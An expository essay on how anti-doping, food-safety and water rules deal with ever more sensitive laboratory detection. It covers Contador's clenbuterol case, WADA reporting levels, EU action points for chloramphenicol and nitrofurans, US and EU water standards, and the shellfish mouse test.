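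Contador blamed Spanish meat he had eaten on 20 and 21 July. WADA and the UCI accepted at the hearing that contaminated meat could have produced 50 pg/mL, and the panel accepted that he had eaten the Spanish meat. But nobody could test it, so the argument depended on how often Spanish cattle contain clenbuterol. European inspectors had tested 23,966 cattle samples for drugs of this type in 2008. WADA calculated a contamination rate of 0.0042%, even counting one unconfirmed Italian case. Contador's statistician, Sheila Bird, answered that the 353 clean tests from the relevant slaughterhouse could not exclude contamination in as many as 1 calf in 100. Her figure is defensible, since the chance of 353 clean results in a row at that rate would be 0.99³⁵³, or about 3%. It is also close to the highest rate that the data allow, and the panel called it extreme. The panel also doubted that a farmer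 would slaughter an animal so soon after dosing it, as Contador's explanation required.

Contador's lawyers had a better argument. They said these rates were irrelevant once clenbuterol had been found in his urine, just as the rarity of lightning strikes is irrelevant once a body has been found in a field with scorch marks on it. Something improbable had already happened, so the panel had to compare the possible explanations with each other. The panel broadly agreed, and said it could still accept contaminated meat as the explanation if the alternatives were less likely.

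WADA and the UCI offered two alternative explanations. Their main theory was that Contador had received a transfusion of red blood cells on 20 July and, the next day, an injection of plasma that was meant to hide the transfusion from blood tests but contained clenbuterol. His urine from 20 July contained a very high concentration of phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic and can leach out of blood bags. One expert also thought his blood values were unusual for him, and WADA listed twelve current or former teammates with doping bans. The panel gave no weight to the teammates' bans and found the analysis of the blood values too speculative. It noted that neither organisation had been confident enough to charge him with a transfusion. It considered the meat and transfusion explanations equally unlikely.

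That left a contaminated food supplement, which Contador's lawyers described as his opponents' fallback position. Contador said that he had taken no supplements between his tests on 20 and 21 July. His teammates had used the same products without testing positive, and all six manufacturers said that they neither used nor stored clenbuterol. Despite this evidence, the panel chose contamination of a supplement as the most likely of the three explanations. Contaminated supplements had caused many positive tests before, including the American swimmer Jessica Hardy's for clenbuterol. But nobody had identified a contaminated product in Contador's case, and the panel seems to have reached its conclusion mainly by eliminating the other two explanations.

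It didn't help him, because he couldn't show that he had been careful when nobody knew which supplement was to blame or how he had come to take it. The rules at the time prescribed a two-year ban for a first offence, and the panel had no discretion to shorten it for proportionality. Contador lost his 2010 Tour title and all his results after 25 January 2011. With credit for time already spent suspended, his ban ended on 5 August 2012, according to CAS (2012). The arbitrators thought it most likely that he had swallowed the drug by accident, yet he received the same ban as a first offender who had taken it deliberately. The amount made no difference to the sentence, although Contador's lawyers said both sides agreed it was too small to have had any effect.

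### The same urine in two laboratories

A laboratory that could only just meet WADA's requirement would have found nothing in Contador's sample, and he would have kept his title. That laboratory would have been fully accredited, just like the one that tested his sample. Athletes don't choose which laboratory tests their samples, and they can't know how sensitive its instruments are.

A difference in sensitivity is also a difference in how far back a laboratory can see. The amount of clenbuterol in the body halves roughly every 35 hours. If one laboratory can detect 2,000 pg/mL and another 50, the second can find the same dose for longer by

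35 hours × log₂(2,000 ÷ 50) = 35 × 5.3 = 186 hours

or almost eight days. Two cyclists could eat the same contaminated stew on the same evening and give samples on the same morning a week later, and only one of them would be in trouble.

WADA can narrow the gap by raising the standard for all laboratories, and it has since cut the concentration of clenbuterol they must be able to detect by a factor of ten, to 0.2 ng/mL. That is still four times the concentration in Contador's urine, so laboratories can still disagree about a case like his. Greater sensitivity also makes accidental exposure a larger problem, because far more people eat traces of a drug in food or medicine than take it to win races, and laboratories that can detect smaller traces will report more of these accidents.

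### Reporting levels

Clenbuterol in meat turned out to be common in some countries. One anti-doping laboratory found the drug in hundreds of athletes' samples over seven years, including 102 from Mexico and 119 from Guatemala. Many of these samples came from the same sporting events, which suggests that the athletes had eaten the same food.

The Code left little room to deal with such cases, because for a drug that the body cannot make, a laboratory had to report either a positive test or nothing. WADA's *Stakeholder Notice regarding meat contamination* (2019) explains that in May 2019 WADA's board created an intermediate result for clenbuterol. Laboratories can now report an "atypical finding", which requires an investigation before anyone decides whether the athlete broke the rules. WADA set the level at 5 ng/mL. *Anabolic Agents and Meat Contamination*, a page from the American anti-doping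 agency USADA, says that WADA extended the approach in June 2021 to three other drugs that farmers use to fatten livestock: ractopamine, zilpaterol and zeranol.

The figure has not changed since. ITA's *Meat Contamination Advice for Athletes* (2025), from the International Testing Agency, which runs testing for many sports federations, applies it to any known meat contaminant and names China, Mexico and Guatemala as the countries of concern. It is very high by the standards of the Contador case:

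| Clenbuterol in urine (ng/mL) | What the figure refers to |
|---|---|
| 5 | Level at or below which a finding is atypical, since 2019 |
| 2 | Level that laboratories had to be able to detect in 2010 |
| 0.2 | Level that they have to be able to detect now |
| 0.05 | Contador, 21 July 2010 |
| 0.007 | Contador, 24 July 2010 |

Contador's result was a hundredth of the present reporting level. Today the anti-doping organisation would have to investigate the source before deciding whether to charge him, whereas in 2010 he started with an established violation and had to explain it. He might still lose, because the investigators would have the same evidence that Spanish meat was almost always clean.

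Even before the rule changed, the country where an athlete had eaten could affect the outcome of a clenbuterol case. Three Chinese swimmers tested positive for clenbuterol in 2016 and 2017, and none of them served a ban. SwimSwam's *WADA Responds to New York Times Report* quotes WADA's explanation that they had eaten contaminated meat and that their levels were between 6 and 50 times lower than 5 ng/mL. That is about 0.1 to 0.8 ng/mL, or between 2 and 17 times Contador's level. The concentration had little to do with the difference in outcome, which is defensible because contaminated meat was a known problem in China and the CAS panel had found that it was not one in Spain.

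Money also affected an athlete's ability to defend himself. In 2019 the British anti-doping agency banned an amateur rugby player for four years over less than 5 ng/mL of clenbuterol. The player, a care assistant, had volunteered for the test. He blamed meat from a market in Cardiff, but Sports Integrity Initiative (2021) reports that he had neither the means nor the money to prove it. He lost his appeal on 24 December 2020. Under the 2021 guidance, the agency would have had to investigate the meat. Contador also lost, although he had been able to pay for a statistician, a pharmacologist and private detectives.

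LawInSport's *WADA releases four laboratory technical documents for 2022* describes a document that made reporting levels a general category, separate from the performance levels that laboratories must meet. The draft of WADA's *2027 International Standard for Laboratories* defines a minimum reporting level as a value below which a laboratory should not report an estimated result as a positive test. The 2022 document also requires laboratories to adjust the result when the urine is unusually concentrated, because otherwise a dehydrated athlete could exceed the level after the same meal that left a teammate below it. For clenbuterol and the other meat contaminants, an amount below the reporting level still leads to an investigation if the laboratory can detect it. Differences between laboratories therefore still affect who is investigated, but they no longer directly determine who is charged.

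Diuretics, which make the body shed water, raised a similar problem. WADA prohibits them because athletes can use them to lose weight quickly or to dilute other drugs in their urine. Chemists traced nine positive tests to permitted generic medicines that contained small amounts of a diuretic, probably left over from the manufacture of another product. The contamination was within FDA's limits for manufacturers, which are based mainly on safety. An athlete could therefore break WADA's rules by taking a pill that met FDA's. WADA's reporting level for diuretics known to contaminate medicines is 20 ng/mL.

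The most recent addition is a reporting level for clomifene, a fertility drug that WADA prohibits because men can use it to raise their testosterone. Some farmers give it to hens to make them lay more, so athletes can ingest it by eating eggs. WADA set the level in a technical letter, TL26, and applied it only to clomifene itself, not to the compounds into which the body converts it. Football Legal's *WADA Publishes New Relevant Materials (September 2025)* (2025) records that WADA's executive committee approved the letter on 11 September 2025 and that WADA published it eleven days later. American factories, by contrast, have waited since 2010 for a better PCB test. WADA can move this fast because the Code lets its executive committee issue technical documents that bind every laboratory, usually as soon as they appear on WADA's website. The committee must consult others first only if the matter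 is not urgent.

The 2027 Code keeps "any reported quantity" as the general rule and expressly allows WADA to set special criteria for reporting particular substances. The 2021 edition added the word "reported" to what had been "any quantity", so the present wording already lets WADA decide what a laboratory reports. The main change for contamination cases in 2027 is in the penalties. At present, an athlete who was not significantly at fault can receive anything from a reprimand to a two-year ban if the drug came from a contaminated product, such as a supplement. The new Code extends this to any "contaminated source", according to *The 2027 World Anti-Doping Code*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird. The finding will still be a violation, but more athletes will be able to argue for a short ban.

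### Small doses under the reporting level

An athlete who wants to stay below a reporting level can look it up. Suppose a sprinter takes clenbuterol in training and has 40 ng/mL in his urine on the day he stops. If the half-life is 35 hours, the concentration falls to the reporting level of 5 ng/mL in three half-lives, or a little over four days. If any detection counted and the laboratory could find 0.05 ng/mL, he could test positive for two weeks. Another athlete could keep taking doses so small that the concentration never reaches 5 ng/mL. Critics of reporting levels worry that both would be mistaken for athletes who had eaten contaminated meat.

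There is a little evidence that this worry is realistic. When the International Olympic Committee retested stored samples from the 2008 Beijing Games, it found clenbuterol in samples from some Jamaican athletes and took no action. Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine* recounts an investigation by the German broadcaster ARD, which doubted that meat was the cause because the organisers and the team had taken precautions over food. Ángel Heredia, a former discus thrower who had developed performance-enhancing drugs, told the reporters he was certain that Jamaican sprinters had used clenbuterol, because their coaches had asked him how to use it. That is one man's account, and it doesn't establish where the clenbuterol in any particular sample came from.

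In its *Board of Directors Statement on Low Level Clenbuterol Findings*, iNADO, the association of national anti-doping organisations, acknowledged that laboratories could not distinguish a low concentration caused by direct use from one caused by meat. Researchers have looked for a chemical difference between the two. Clenbuterol has two mirror-image forms, which the manufactured drug contains in equal amounts, but an animal's body removes one faster than the other. A reliable test based on this difference would make the reporting level largely unnecessary. Without one, a rule that counts every trace can't catch more dopers without also banning people who ate contaminated meat.

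Defenders of the reporting level can also point out that the laboratory still reports the trace. Investigators can then ask where the athlete has been, check whether teammates who ate the same food have it too, and test again later to see whether it has gone. The levels apply only to substances with a known innocent source, so they don't help an athlete who takes small doses of most other steroids.

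This is a good reply as long as somebody investigates. ITA's *肉类污染 给运动员的建议* (2026), the Chinese edition of the agency's leaflet, advises athletes to keep restaurant addresses, photographs of menus, receipts and a note of how much meat they ate. These records are useful to an honest athlete, but a dishonest athlete can collect the same evidence by ordering a steak. If an agency closes every case from Mexico on such evidence, it has in effect replaced "any detection" with a limit of 5 ng/mL for anyone who has been there.

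### The Delaney Clause and its exception for animal drugs

The Delaney Clause, which the US Congress added to food law in 1958, forbids the FDA to approve a food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. The clause set no tolerance and named no detection method. Chemists at the time usually measured in parts per million. Within about twenty years they could often detect parts per billion, so the clause then applied to traces that nobody could have found in 1958.

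The FDA tried to make an exception for trivial risks. It wanted to approve a cosmetic dye, Orange No. 17, whose lifetime cancer risk it estimated at no more than 1 in 19 billion. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the parallel clause for colourings allowed no such exception. Another court reached the same conclusion in 1992 for pesticide residues in processed food. Congress removed pesticides from the clause in 1996 and instead required a "reasonable certainty" of no harm.

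Animal drugs have had their own rule since 1962. Cattle farmers were using diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that causes cancer, and Congress allowed such drugs if "no residue" would be found in the meat by methods the government had prescribed or approved. Any amount too small for the official method to detect therefore legally counted as no residue. In the early 1970s, government scientists used a radioactive tracer to find DES in the livers of treated cattle, but the tracer test was not an official method. The FDA tried to withdraw the drug on general safety grounds, lost in court in 1974 because it had not held a hearing, and banned DES in 1979.

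Better detection thus made the original clause stricter without any vote, until courts were enforcing it against negligible risks and Congress had to intervene. Under the animal-drug exception, better detection had no legal effect unless FDA adopted the new method, and a carcinogen stayed on the market for years. FDA later made better use of its control over the method. Under regulations from 1987, it calculates the residue concentration that would add at most a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer, and the drug's maker must supply a test that can detect that concentration. Meat that passes this test remains legal even if a chemist later invents one a hundred times more sensitive.

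## How do rules set a fixed limit and still keep pace with better methods?

European law once treated any confirmed trace of a banned veterinary drug in food as a violation, as the anti-doping rule does for most banned drugs. In 2005 the European Union (EU) switched to fixed numerical limits, and since 2022 it has combined published limits with a duty to lower them as laboratories improve. Water laws in Europe and the United States connect limits to methods through permit renewals, a fixed ratio and a six-year review.

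### Chloramphenicol in imported shrimp

Chloramphenicol is an antibiotic that doctors still use for some eye infections and for meningitis. It can cause aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow stops making blood cells. *Chloramphenicol*, a WHO monograph, puts the frequency at one in 24,000 to 40,000 courses of treatment and the death rate at more than half of patients with the disease. The risk doesn't seem to depend on the dose, and researchers have found no laboratory animal that develops the disease, so toxicologists could not name a safe amount. The EU banned the drug in food-producing animals in 1994. Between 1993 and 1995 it also banned the nitrofurans, a group of cheap antibacterial drugs that may cause cancer.

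In September 2001, European laboratories found chloramphenicol in shrimp from China, Vietnam and Indonesia. They then found it in so many Chinese products, including honey, rabbit and poultry, that the EU banned further imports in January 2002, according to Chromatography Online. Nitrofuran findings followed within months. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) attributed the sudden increase in findings mainly to better methods.

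Laboratories had also changed what they looked for when testing for nitrofurans. Older tests detected the drugs themselves, which disappear quickly from an animal's body, while newer tests detect breakdown products that bind to the meat and can stay there for weeks. Kennedy recalls in *Analytical methods for nitrofurans* that his laboratory in Northern Ireland had never found the nitrofuran furazolidone in local pigs. When the laboratory instead tested 200 pig kidneys for a breakdown product of the drug, it found the product in 16% of them.

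European law at the time treated any confirmed amount as a violation, so whether a shipment passed depended on the smallest amount the laboratory could confirm. FDA compared detection levels for chloramphenicol in 2002 in a bulletin on shrimp testing: 5 µg/kg for the official American method, 2.5 in Canada and 0.3 in the EU. Shrimp with 1 µg/kg would therefore have passed in the United States and Canada but failed in the EU. Laboratories within the EU also differed, and exporting countries complained, in Kennedy's view "not unreasonably", that they had to match the most sensitive one.

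This was expensive for Thailand, then the world's largest exporter of farmed shrimp. Until 2001 it tested for the nitrofurans themselves, with a method that could quantify 10 µg/kg, and reported the results to the European Commission. Its first shipments to test positive came in March 2002. Phongvivat, in *Nitrofurans Case Study*, describes an emergency budget of 288 million baht, about 7.2 million US dollars, for six high-end mass spectrometers and the staff to run them. Thailand then tested every lot before export, and the EU lifted its special measures in 2003.

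The new tests detected some real misuse. When European laboratories began using them within Europe, they found nitrofurans on 47 Portuguese farms in the first round of one investigation. Some chloramphenicol findings were also far above trace levels. Most of the positive shrimp samples that EU countries reported between 2000 and 2003 contained 0.1 to 7.7 µg/kg, but one contained 297 µg/kg.

Results were less trustworthy at low concentrations. In 2003, Jaap Hanekamp, a Dutch critic of the policy, described a German trial in which organisers sent laboratories shrimp with and without added chloramphenicol. Half the laboratories reported the drug in the shrimp with none added. In his article *Zero tolerance both problematic, 'ever-moving'*, published by the Global Seafood Alliance, Hanekamp acknowledges that these shrimp might have contained a natural trace, since a soil bacterium makes chloramphenicol.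 False positives and natural traces are both problems for a rule under which one confirmed trace can condemn a shipment.

### A performance standard becomes a limit

In March 2003 the Commission introduced "minimum required performance limits" for laboratories (European Commission, 2003). Every official laboratory had to be able to confirm 0.3 µg/kg of chloramphenicol and 1 µg/kg of each nitrofuran breakdown product. As with WADA's performance levels, a laboratory with much more sensitive methods could act on amounts below these limits, so two laboratories that met the standard could disagree about the same shipment.

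*Methodological principles and scientific methods to be taken into account* (Knutsen, Alexander and colleagues, 2018), guidance from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), explains how the Commission turned the same figures into limits for imports in January 2005. Food at or above the figure was illegal, while food below it could enter the market. The Commission and the member countries later agreed to treat food produced inside the EU the same way.

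This ended much of the unequal treatment, but it created a tolerance for drugs that the EU had banned outright. Kennedy had warned in 2004 that farmers would use banned drugs systematically if nobody acted on findings below a limit. The 2005 decision partly addressed this concern by requiring authorities to record these findings. Four or more findings of the same substance from the same origin within six months counted as a pattern, which the authorities had to report to the Commission. The Commission then raised it with the exporting country.

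Officials based the limits of 0.3 and 1 µg/kg on the amounts laboratories could confirm, not on toxicity. The limits stayed in force for almost 18 years while instruments improved. FDA, for example, moved from methods that confirmed chloramphenicol at 1 µg/kg or more to one that confirmed it at 0.1 µg/kg.

### Reference points for action

The current rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/1871* (2019). It replaces the old figures with "reference points for action", or action points for short. The Commission must set them at the lowest level that official laboratories can achieve and review them regularly. The regulation gave laboratories three years to adapt, and the new figures took effect on 28 November 2022:

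| Substance | Old limit (µg/kg) | Action point since November 2022 (µg/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Chloramphenicol | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Each nitrofuran breakdown product | 1 | 0.5 |

According to Knutsen and colleagues, a network of reference laboratories proposes the "lowest level". It collects the figures that official laboratories achieve and picks the lowest one that is reasonably achievable. Suppose that the lowest concentrations of a drug that twenty laboratories can confirm range from 0.02 to 0.15 µg/kg. The network might propose 0.15, which all of them can reach, rather than the best laboratory's 0.02. If one laboratory then buys an instrument that can confirm 0.005, nothing changes for exporters until other laboratories catch up and the Commission amends the regulation.

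The regulation also requires a safety test, because the smallest amount that laboratories can confirm might still be harmful. An action point passes if

screening value ÷ daily food intake per kilogram of body weight ≥ smallest concentration that laboratories can confirm

The screening value is a daily dose that EFSA considers low enough to be of little concern. For most banned drugs there is too little data to work out a safe dose, so EFSA used the acceptable daily intakes of 176 permitted veterinary drugs, which are better studied. It divided these drugs into two groups and took the lowest intake in each. For drugs that act on the nervous or reproductive system, and for corticoids (steroids such as dexamethasone), the lowest is 0.0042 µg per kilogram of body weight. That figure is for clenbuterol, which European vets may use for some purposes. For the remaining drugs, the lowest is 0.22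 µg per kilogram. A third value, 0.0025 µg per kilogram, covers substances that may damage DNA and comes from data on more than 500 chemicals tested for cancer in animals.

In this example, a laboratory can confirm a concentration of 1 µg/kg, and a 60 kg adult eats 1 kg of the food a day. The adult therefore eats 1/60 kg of the food per kilogram of body weight each day.

For a drug with a screening value of 0.22:

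0.22 ÷ (1/60) = 13.2 µg/kg, which is more than 1, so the action point passes

For a drug with a screening value of 0.0042:

0.0042 ÷ (1/60) = 0.25 µg/kg, which is less than 1, so it fails

In the second case the adult could swallow four times the screening value from food in which the laboratory found nothing.

The test is easier to pass with an adult's intake than with EFSA's method, which uses the age group that eats the most for its body weight. For drugs that can get into milk, that group is children. The examples that Knutsen and colleagues give for milk imply an intake of 0.18 kg per kilogram of body weight, eleven times the adult's. With that figure, the first drug barely passes, at 1.2 µg/kg. For the second, the laboratory would have to confirm 0.023 µg/kg, but the lowest level it can confirm is 43 times higher. Knutsen and colleagues tried the test on three banned substances with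 invented but plausible laboratory limits, and all three failed.

The toxicological test can show that the limit is too high, but passing it is not a reason to raise the limit. In the adult example, 13.2 µg/kg would be safe, but the action point would stay at 1 µg/kg, the lowest concentration the laboratory can confirm. That makes sense if the aim is to stop farmers using the drugs, because a residue is evidence of use even when it is harmless.

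If the test fails, laboratories should first try to improve their methods. When a significant improvement is unlikely in the short to medium term, the Commission can ask EFSA for a full risk assessment of the substance. EFSA may conclude that the amount is safe, since the screening values are deliberately cautious. If its assessment is inconclusive and nobody can guarantee that the lowest achievable amount is safe, the reference laboratories must work on more sensitive methods. The Commission must then set the action point low enough "to stimulate improvement". Limits usually follow what laboratories can measure, but this one can be set lower than they can currently reach.

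Some substances, including those that cause blood disorders or are very potent carcinogens, skip the screening test and go directly to EFSA. Chloramphenicol is one of them. EFSA's assessments of chloramphenicol in 2014 and the nitrofurans in 2015 left enough uncertainty about both that the Commission called for more sensitive methods when it halved the limits.

### Findings below the action point

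Food that contains less of a banned drug than the action point may stay on the market, but the authorities must still investigate whether somebody used the drug illegally. They keep a record of the findings, and if findings from one source form a pattern, they inform the European Commission and the other member countries. The Commission wrote in the preamble that action points should "in no way serve as a pretext for condoning the illegal use" of banned drugs.

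The EU has in effect separated two decisions that the old rule combined. Whether a shipment is legal now depends on a published limit, while any confirmed trace is enough to start an inquiry, much as it is for meat contaminants in anti-doping. A country with better laboratories will still open more inquiries than its neighbours, but an exporter whose shrimp contain 0.05 µg/kg of chloramphenicol no longer loses the shipment if it arrives at a port whose laboratory can detect that amount.

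The system depends on authorities investigating findings below the action point, even though this costs money and doesn't take any food off the market. The regulation requires countries to report a finding through the EU's rapid alert system only if it reaches that point, so it is harder for outsiders to see whether anyone is investigating the smaller ones.

### The crayfish exception

Laboratories detect the banned drug nitrofurazone by testing for its breakdown product, semicarbazide. In the early 2000s they began finding semicarbazide in food that had never been exposed to the drug. One source was a treatment for the flour in breadcrumbs on chicken products, and another was the plastic seal in the lids of baby-food jars.

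Some animals also seem to produce semicarbazide themselves. Belgian researchers raised giant freshwater prawns without nitrofurazone and found semicarbazide in the shells and 0.5 µg/kg in the meat. The shells of other wild-caught crustaceans contained up to 12.6 µg/kg. A 2011 article in Global Aquaculture Advocate reported these results and concluded that semicarbazide is useless as a marker. That conclusion suited the seafood trade, and the article had an author who led an association of seafood importers. The Commission still found the evidence good enough to make an exception for crayfish in 2019.

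Under the old limit of 1 µg/kg, meat containing 0.5 µg/kg was legal. The Commission then halved the limit to 0.5 µg/kg, an amount that an untreated animal can contain, and food at this new action point is illegal.

For crayfish, semicarbazide now counts against the producer only if the authorities have established illegal use, which the regulation defines as finding a breakdown product of at least one other nitrofuran. A European Commission amendment that took effect in December 2024 extended this exception to gelatine, milk powder and several other products in which processing can create semicarbazide, though not to infant formula. The exception protects honest producers, but a crayfish farmer who uses only nitrofurazone will probably escape, because each nitrofuran leaves its own breakdown product and nitrofurazone's is semicarbazide. The exception also omits prawns, although the Belgian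 experiment used them.

More sensitive instruments can't solve this problem, because they would find natural semicarbazide in more animals. Kennedy suggested looking for better markers instead. In eggs, for example, some of the drug itself survives, and finding it would rule out breadcrumbs and jar lids as the source.

### "Sufficiently sensitive" methods in American permits

American water law keeps the limit fixed and updates the choice of test. EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System (NPDES)* (2014) extended the "sufficiently sensitive" requirement from mercury to chemical pollutants in general. As in Hanlon's mercury memorandum, an approved method qualifies if it can quantify the pollutant at the level of the criterion or the permit limit. A method that can quantify the pollutant in the discharge, but not at either of those levels, now qualifies only when a factory applies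 for a permit. The approved method with the lowest limit of quantification also qualifies, however high that limit is.

Suppose a pollutant has a criterion of 10 ppt and three approved methods, which can quantify concentrations down to 200, 5 and 0.5 ppt. A factory that discharges 600 ppt may use the least sensitive method in its permit application, since the result will still show that it needs a limit. Once it has a permit with a limit of 10 ppt, it must use one of the other two, because a reading of "less than 200" can't show compliance. If the state later lowers the limit to 1 ppt, only the most sensitive method will do. If the state lowers it to 0.1 ppt, the factory must still use that method, even though it can't show whether a discharge of 0.3 ppt is legal.

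The permitting authority, usually a state agency, decides whether a method qualifies. The 2014 rule didn't change existing permits, so the authority normally applies it at renewal, about every five years. A factory that uses a method that doesn't qualify risks having its application declared incomplete, which gives it a reason to keep up with better methods.

Several commenters worried about cost. EPA replied that different methods of measuring the same pollutant generally had similar prices. It conceded that a more sensitive method could reveal unnoticed pollution and that a factory might then have to install new treatment equipment. EPA did not count this as a cost of the rule because the permit limit had not changed. That is legally correct, but the effect on a factory that had reported "not detected" for twenty years is much like that of a stricter limit.

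EPA avoided the problem of the Delaney Clause by making an allowance for permits with "no detect" limits. Some of these limits describe what a particular treatment technology could achieve, as measured by the methods of the time. If a later method can detect what that technology leaves behind, the authority may decide that the old method is still sensitive enough. It has no reason to do so if the technology eliminates the discharge.

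### A ratio in European water law

The EU sets environmental quality standards for pollutants in rivers and lakes, and its member countries monitor the water. Commission Directive 2009/90/EC sets minimum requirements for their methods. The limit of quantification may be at most 30% of the quality standard, and the measurement uncertainty at the standard may be at most 50%. For a standard of 10 ng/L, a laboratory may use any method that can quantify 3 ng/L and meets the uncertainty limit.

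This is a performance-criteria rule that adjusts automatically in one direction. If legislators lower the standard to 1 ng/L, laboratories must be able to quantify 0.3 ng/L, with no amendment to the directive. But if methods improve and the standard stays the same, laboratories have no duty to adopt the better ones.

Some standards are so low that laboratories can't realistically quantify 30% of them. In 2013 the EU set an annual average of 0.65 ng/L for PFOS, one of the PFAS chemicals, so a laboratory would need to quantify 0.195 ng/L. The standard for the insecticide heptachlor was 0.0002 ng/L. Where no method meets the criteria, the directive requires the best available techniques "not entailing excessive costs". National authorities decide what is excessive, so a government that doesn't want to find a problem has some room to reject a good method as too expensive.

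The treatment of low readings adds to this incentive. When an authority calculates an annual average, it counts a result below the limit of quantification as half that limit. If the standard is 10 ng/L and the method can quantify down to 3 ng/L, a year of such results averages 1.5 ng/L, well within the standard. If the method can quantify only down to 30 ng/L, the same clean river would average 15 ng/L and appear to fail. To prevent this, authorities report an average below the limit of quantification as "less than 30". Since 2013, if the authority used the best affordable technique and its limit of quantification is above the standard, the result doesn't count in the assessment of the river's chemical status. This keeps a clean river from failing wrongly, but it also excludes the result for a polluted river at 25 ng/L.

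The directive has no timetable for reviewing its percentages. The pressure to keep up with better methods comes from the standards. The 2013 legislation required the Commission to review the list of priority pollutants at least every six years, but the Commission did not propose the next update until October 2022. The Commission can take a member country to court for inadequate monitoring, but no comparable body makes the Commission keep to its own schedule.

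### The six-year review of American drinking water

For drinking water, EPA first sets a health goal, which is normally zero for a substance likely to cause cancer. It then sets the enforceable limit as close to that goal as is feasible, considering treatment, cost and measurement. The practical quantitation level is the lowest concentration that laboratories can reliably measure in routine work. A water supplier can't show that it meets a limit below that level, so for some carcinogens EPA has set the limit at the quantitation level.

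PFOA and PFOS are recent examples. In April 2024 EPA set a health goal of zero for both and a limit of 4 ng/L, equal to the practical quantitation level. Suppliers comply if their average over a year is no higher than 4 ng/L, and any single result below 4 counts as zero. Suppose a supplier's quarterly results are 3.8, 3.8, 3.8 and 6 ng/L. The true average is 4.35, which is over the limit, but for compliance it is

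(0 + 0 + 0 + 6) ÷ 4 = 1.5 ng/L

The European method of counting half would give 3 ng/L. Counting zero instead protects suppliers from penalties based on unreliable readings, but also makes the limit noticeably weaker than it looks.

Water suppliers do not yet have to meet the limits for PFOA and PFOS. The 2024 rule set a deadline of April 2029. In May 2025 EPA announced that it would keep both limits but propose extending the deadline to 2031. Water suppliers and chemical manufacturers had already challenged the rule in a federal appeals court. In September 2025 EPA asked that court to strike down the rule's limits on several other PFAS, but it continued to defend the limits for PFOA and PFOS.

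The Safe Drinking Water Act requires EPA to review every drinking-water standard at least once every six years and to revise it "as appropriate". EPA considers, among other things, whether laboratories can now measure lower concentrations than they could when it set the limit. A revision may not weaken health protection, so a limit tied to the quantitation level can normally only fall. The first review of the PFOA and PFOS limits is due by 2030. If EPA extends the compliance deadline to 2031, it will have to review the limits before any supplier has to meet them.

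A citizen can sue EPA for missing a review, but the words "as appropriate" leave EPA free to finish the review and change nothing. The industrial solvents trichloroethylene and tetrachloroethylene both have a health goal of zero, but around 1990 EPA set their limits at 5 µg/L, the practical quantitation level at the time. In its 2010 review EPA found that laboratories could measure smaller amounts and listed both solvents for revision, but fifteen years later the limits were still 5 µg/L.

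### Who has to act

| Rule | Who decides | How often | What discourages neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU action points for banned veterinary drugs | The Commission, after consulting reference laboratories | "Regularly", with no set interval | A legal duty to follow the lowest achievable level |
| "Sufficiently sensitive" methods in US permits | The state or EPA office that issues the permit | At renewal, usually every five years | The office can refuse an application that uses a poor method |
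| Directive 2009/90/EC | National authorities choose the method, and EU legislators set the standard | Whenever the standard changes | The Commission can sue a member country |
| US drinking-water limits | EPA | At least every six years | Citizens can sue over a missed review, and revisions can't weaken protection |

The American permit rule is probably the hardest to neglect, because a factory that needs a new permit has to use an adequate test to get one. Under the other three, somebody in government has to start the work, and whoever would pay for a lower limit usually prefers that nobody does. The EU's action points for chloramphenicol and nitrofurans have not changed since the Commission adopted them in 2019, although it has amended the regulation twice. That may mean laboratories haven't improved enough, but it is hard to tell without a fixed review date. The permit rule also can't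 help where EPA has approved only one method and it is a poor one, as with PCBs in wastewater.

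## What happens when the reference method is replaced?

The American and European water rules let laboratories switch to a better test without much argument about the limit, because the old and new tests usually measure the same pollutant. In 2011, however, the EU began replacing its official test for toxins in shellfish, which recorded whether mice died, with one that measures the amounts of particular chemicals. Most of the numerical limits stayed the same, but some shellfish that would have failed the old test now pass, and vice versa.

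Mussels, oysters and cockles filter algae from seawater, and some algae make toxins that build up in the shellfish. EU law limits several groups of these toxins. The lipophilic (fat-soluble) toxins include yessotoxins, okadaic acid and azaspiracids, the last two of which cause vomiting and diarrhoea. The paralytic toxins, chiefly saxitoxin and its relatives, dissolve in water and can kill people by stopping their breathing.

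### The mouse test

*Commission Regulation (EU) No 15/2011* (2011) described the mouse test for lipophilic toxins in shellfish and set the date for its end. A laboratory minced the shellfish, extracted the toxins with acetone, evaporated the acetone and injected the residue into the abdomens of three mice. Each mouse received the extract from 25 g of whole shellfish or 5 g of the digestive gland. A sample failed if two of the three mice died within 24 hours.

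European law never required a single version of the test. *Commission Regulation (EC) No 2074/2005* (2005) allowed several procedures with different solvents, and the solvent affected which toxins reached the mice. One version used diethyl ether and could lose the yessotoxins during extraction. Results also varied with the sex, strain and weight of the mice, according to the review *Risk Assessment of Shellfish Toxins*.

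The limit for okadaic acid is 160 µg/kg. EFSA's *Marine biotoxins in shellfish* (2009) estimated a 40% chance that the mouse test would detect that amount, so mussels exactly at the limit were more likely to pass than fail. EFSA also found that, among shellfish cleared for sale by official controls, a 400 g portion at the 95th percentile contained 96 µg of okadaic acid, or 240 µg/kg, which is one and a half times the limit.

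The test did better with azaspiracids, which have the same limit. It had a 95% chance of detecting 160 µg/kg but only about a 5% chance of detecting 80 µg/kg, so regulators could not have used it to enforce a much lower limit.

Yessotoxins caused the opposite problem. They can kill injected mice at concentrations below their legal limit, but nobody has shown that they make people ill. The review *Dinophysis Toxins* says that yessotoxins entered European and Japanese law because of false positives in the mouse test. The choice of test therefore influenced which substances the law restricted, as well as how strictly.

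### Dead mice and no known toxin

In 2001, cockles from the Thames Estuary, the Wash and the Burry Inlet in Wales began killing mice within about 20 minutes, whereas the known diarrhoeal toxins take between one and 24 hours. *Atypical 'DSP' Positives in Cockles* (Higman, Morris and colleagues, 2002) describes the search for a cause at the government laboratory in Weymouth. Zinc can kill mice in a related test, but the cockles contained about a hundredth of the amount needed. Their fatty acid levels were about a thousandth of those in shellfish where fatty acids had caused false positives. Chemical analysis found none of the known algal toxins. The effect weakened or disappeared when the laboratory stored the shellfish for several days, even in a freezer, which made the result hard for others to repeat.

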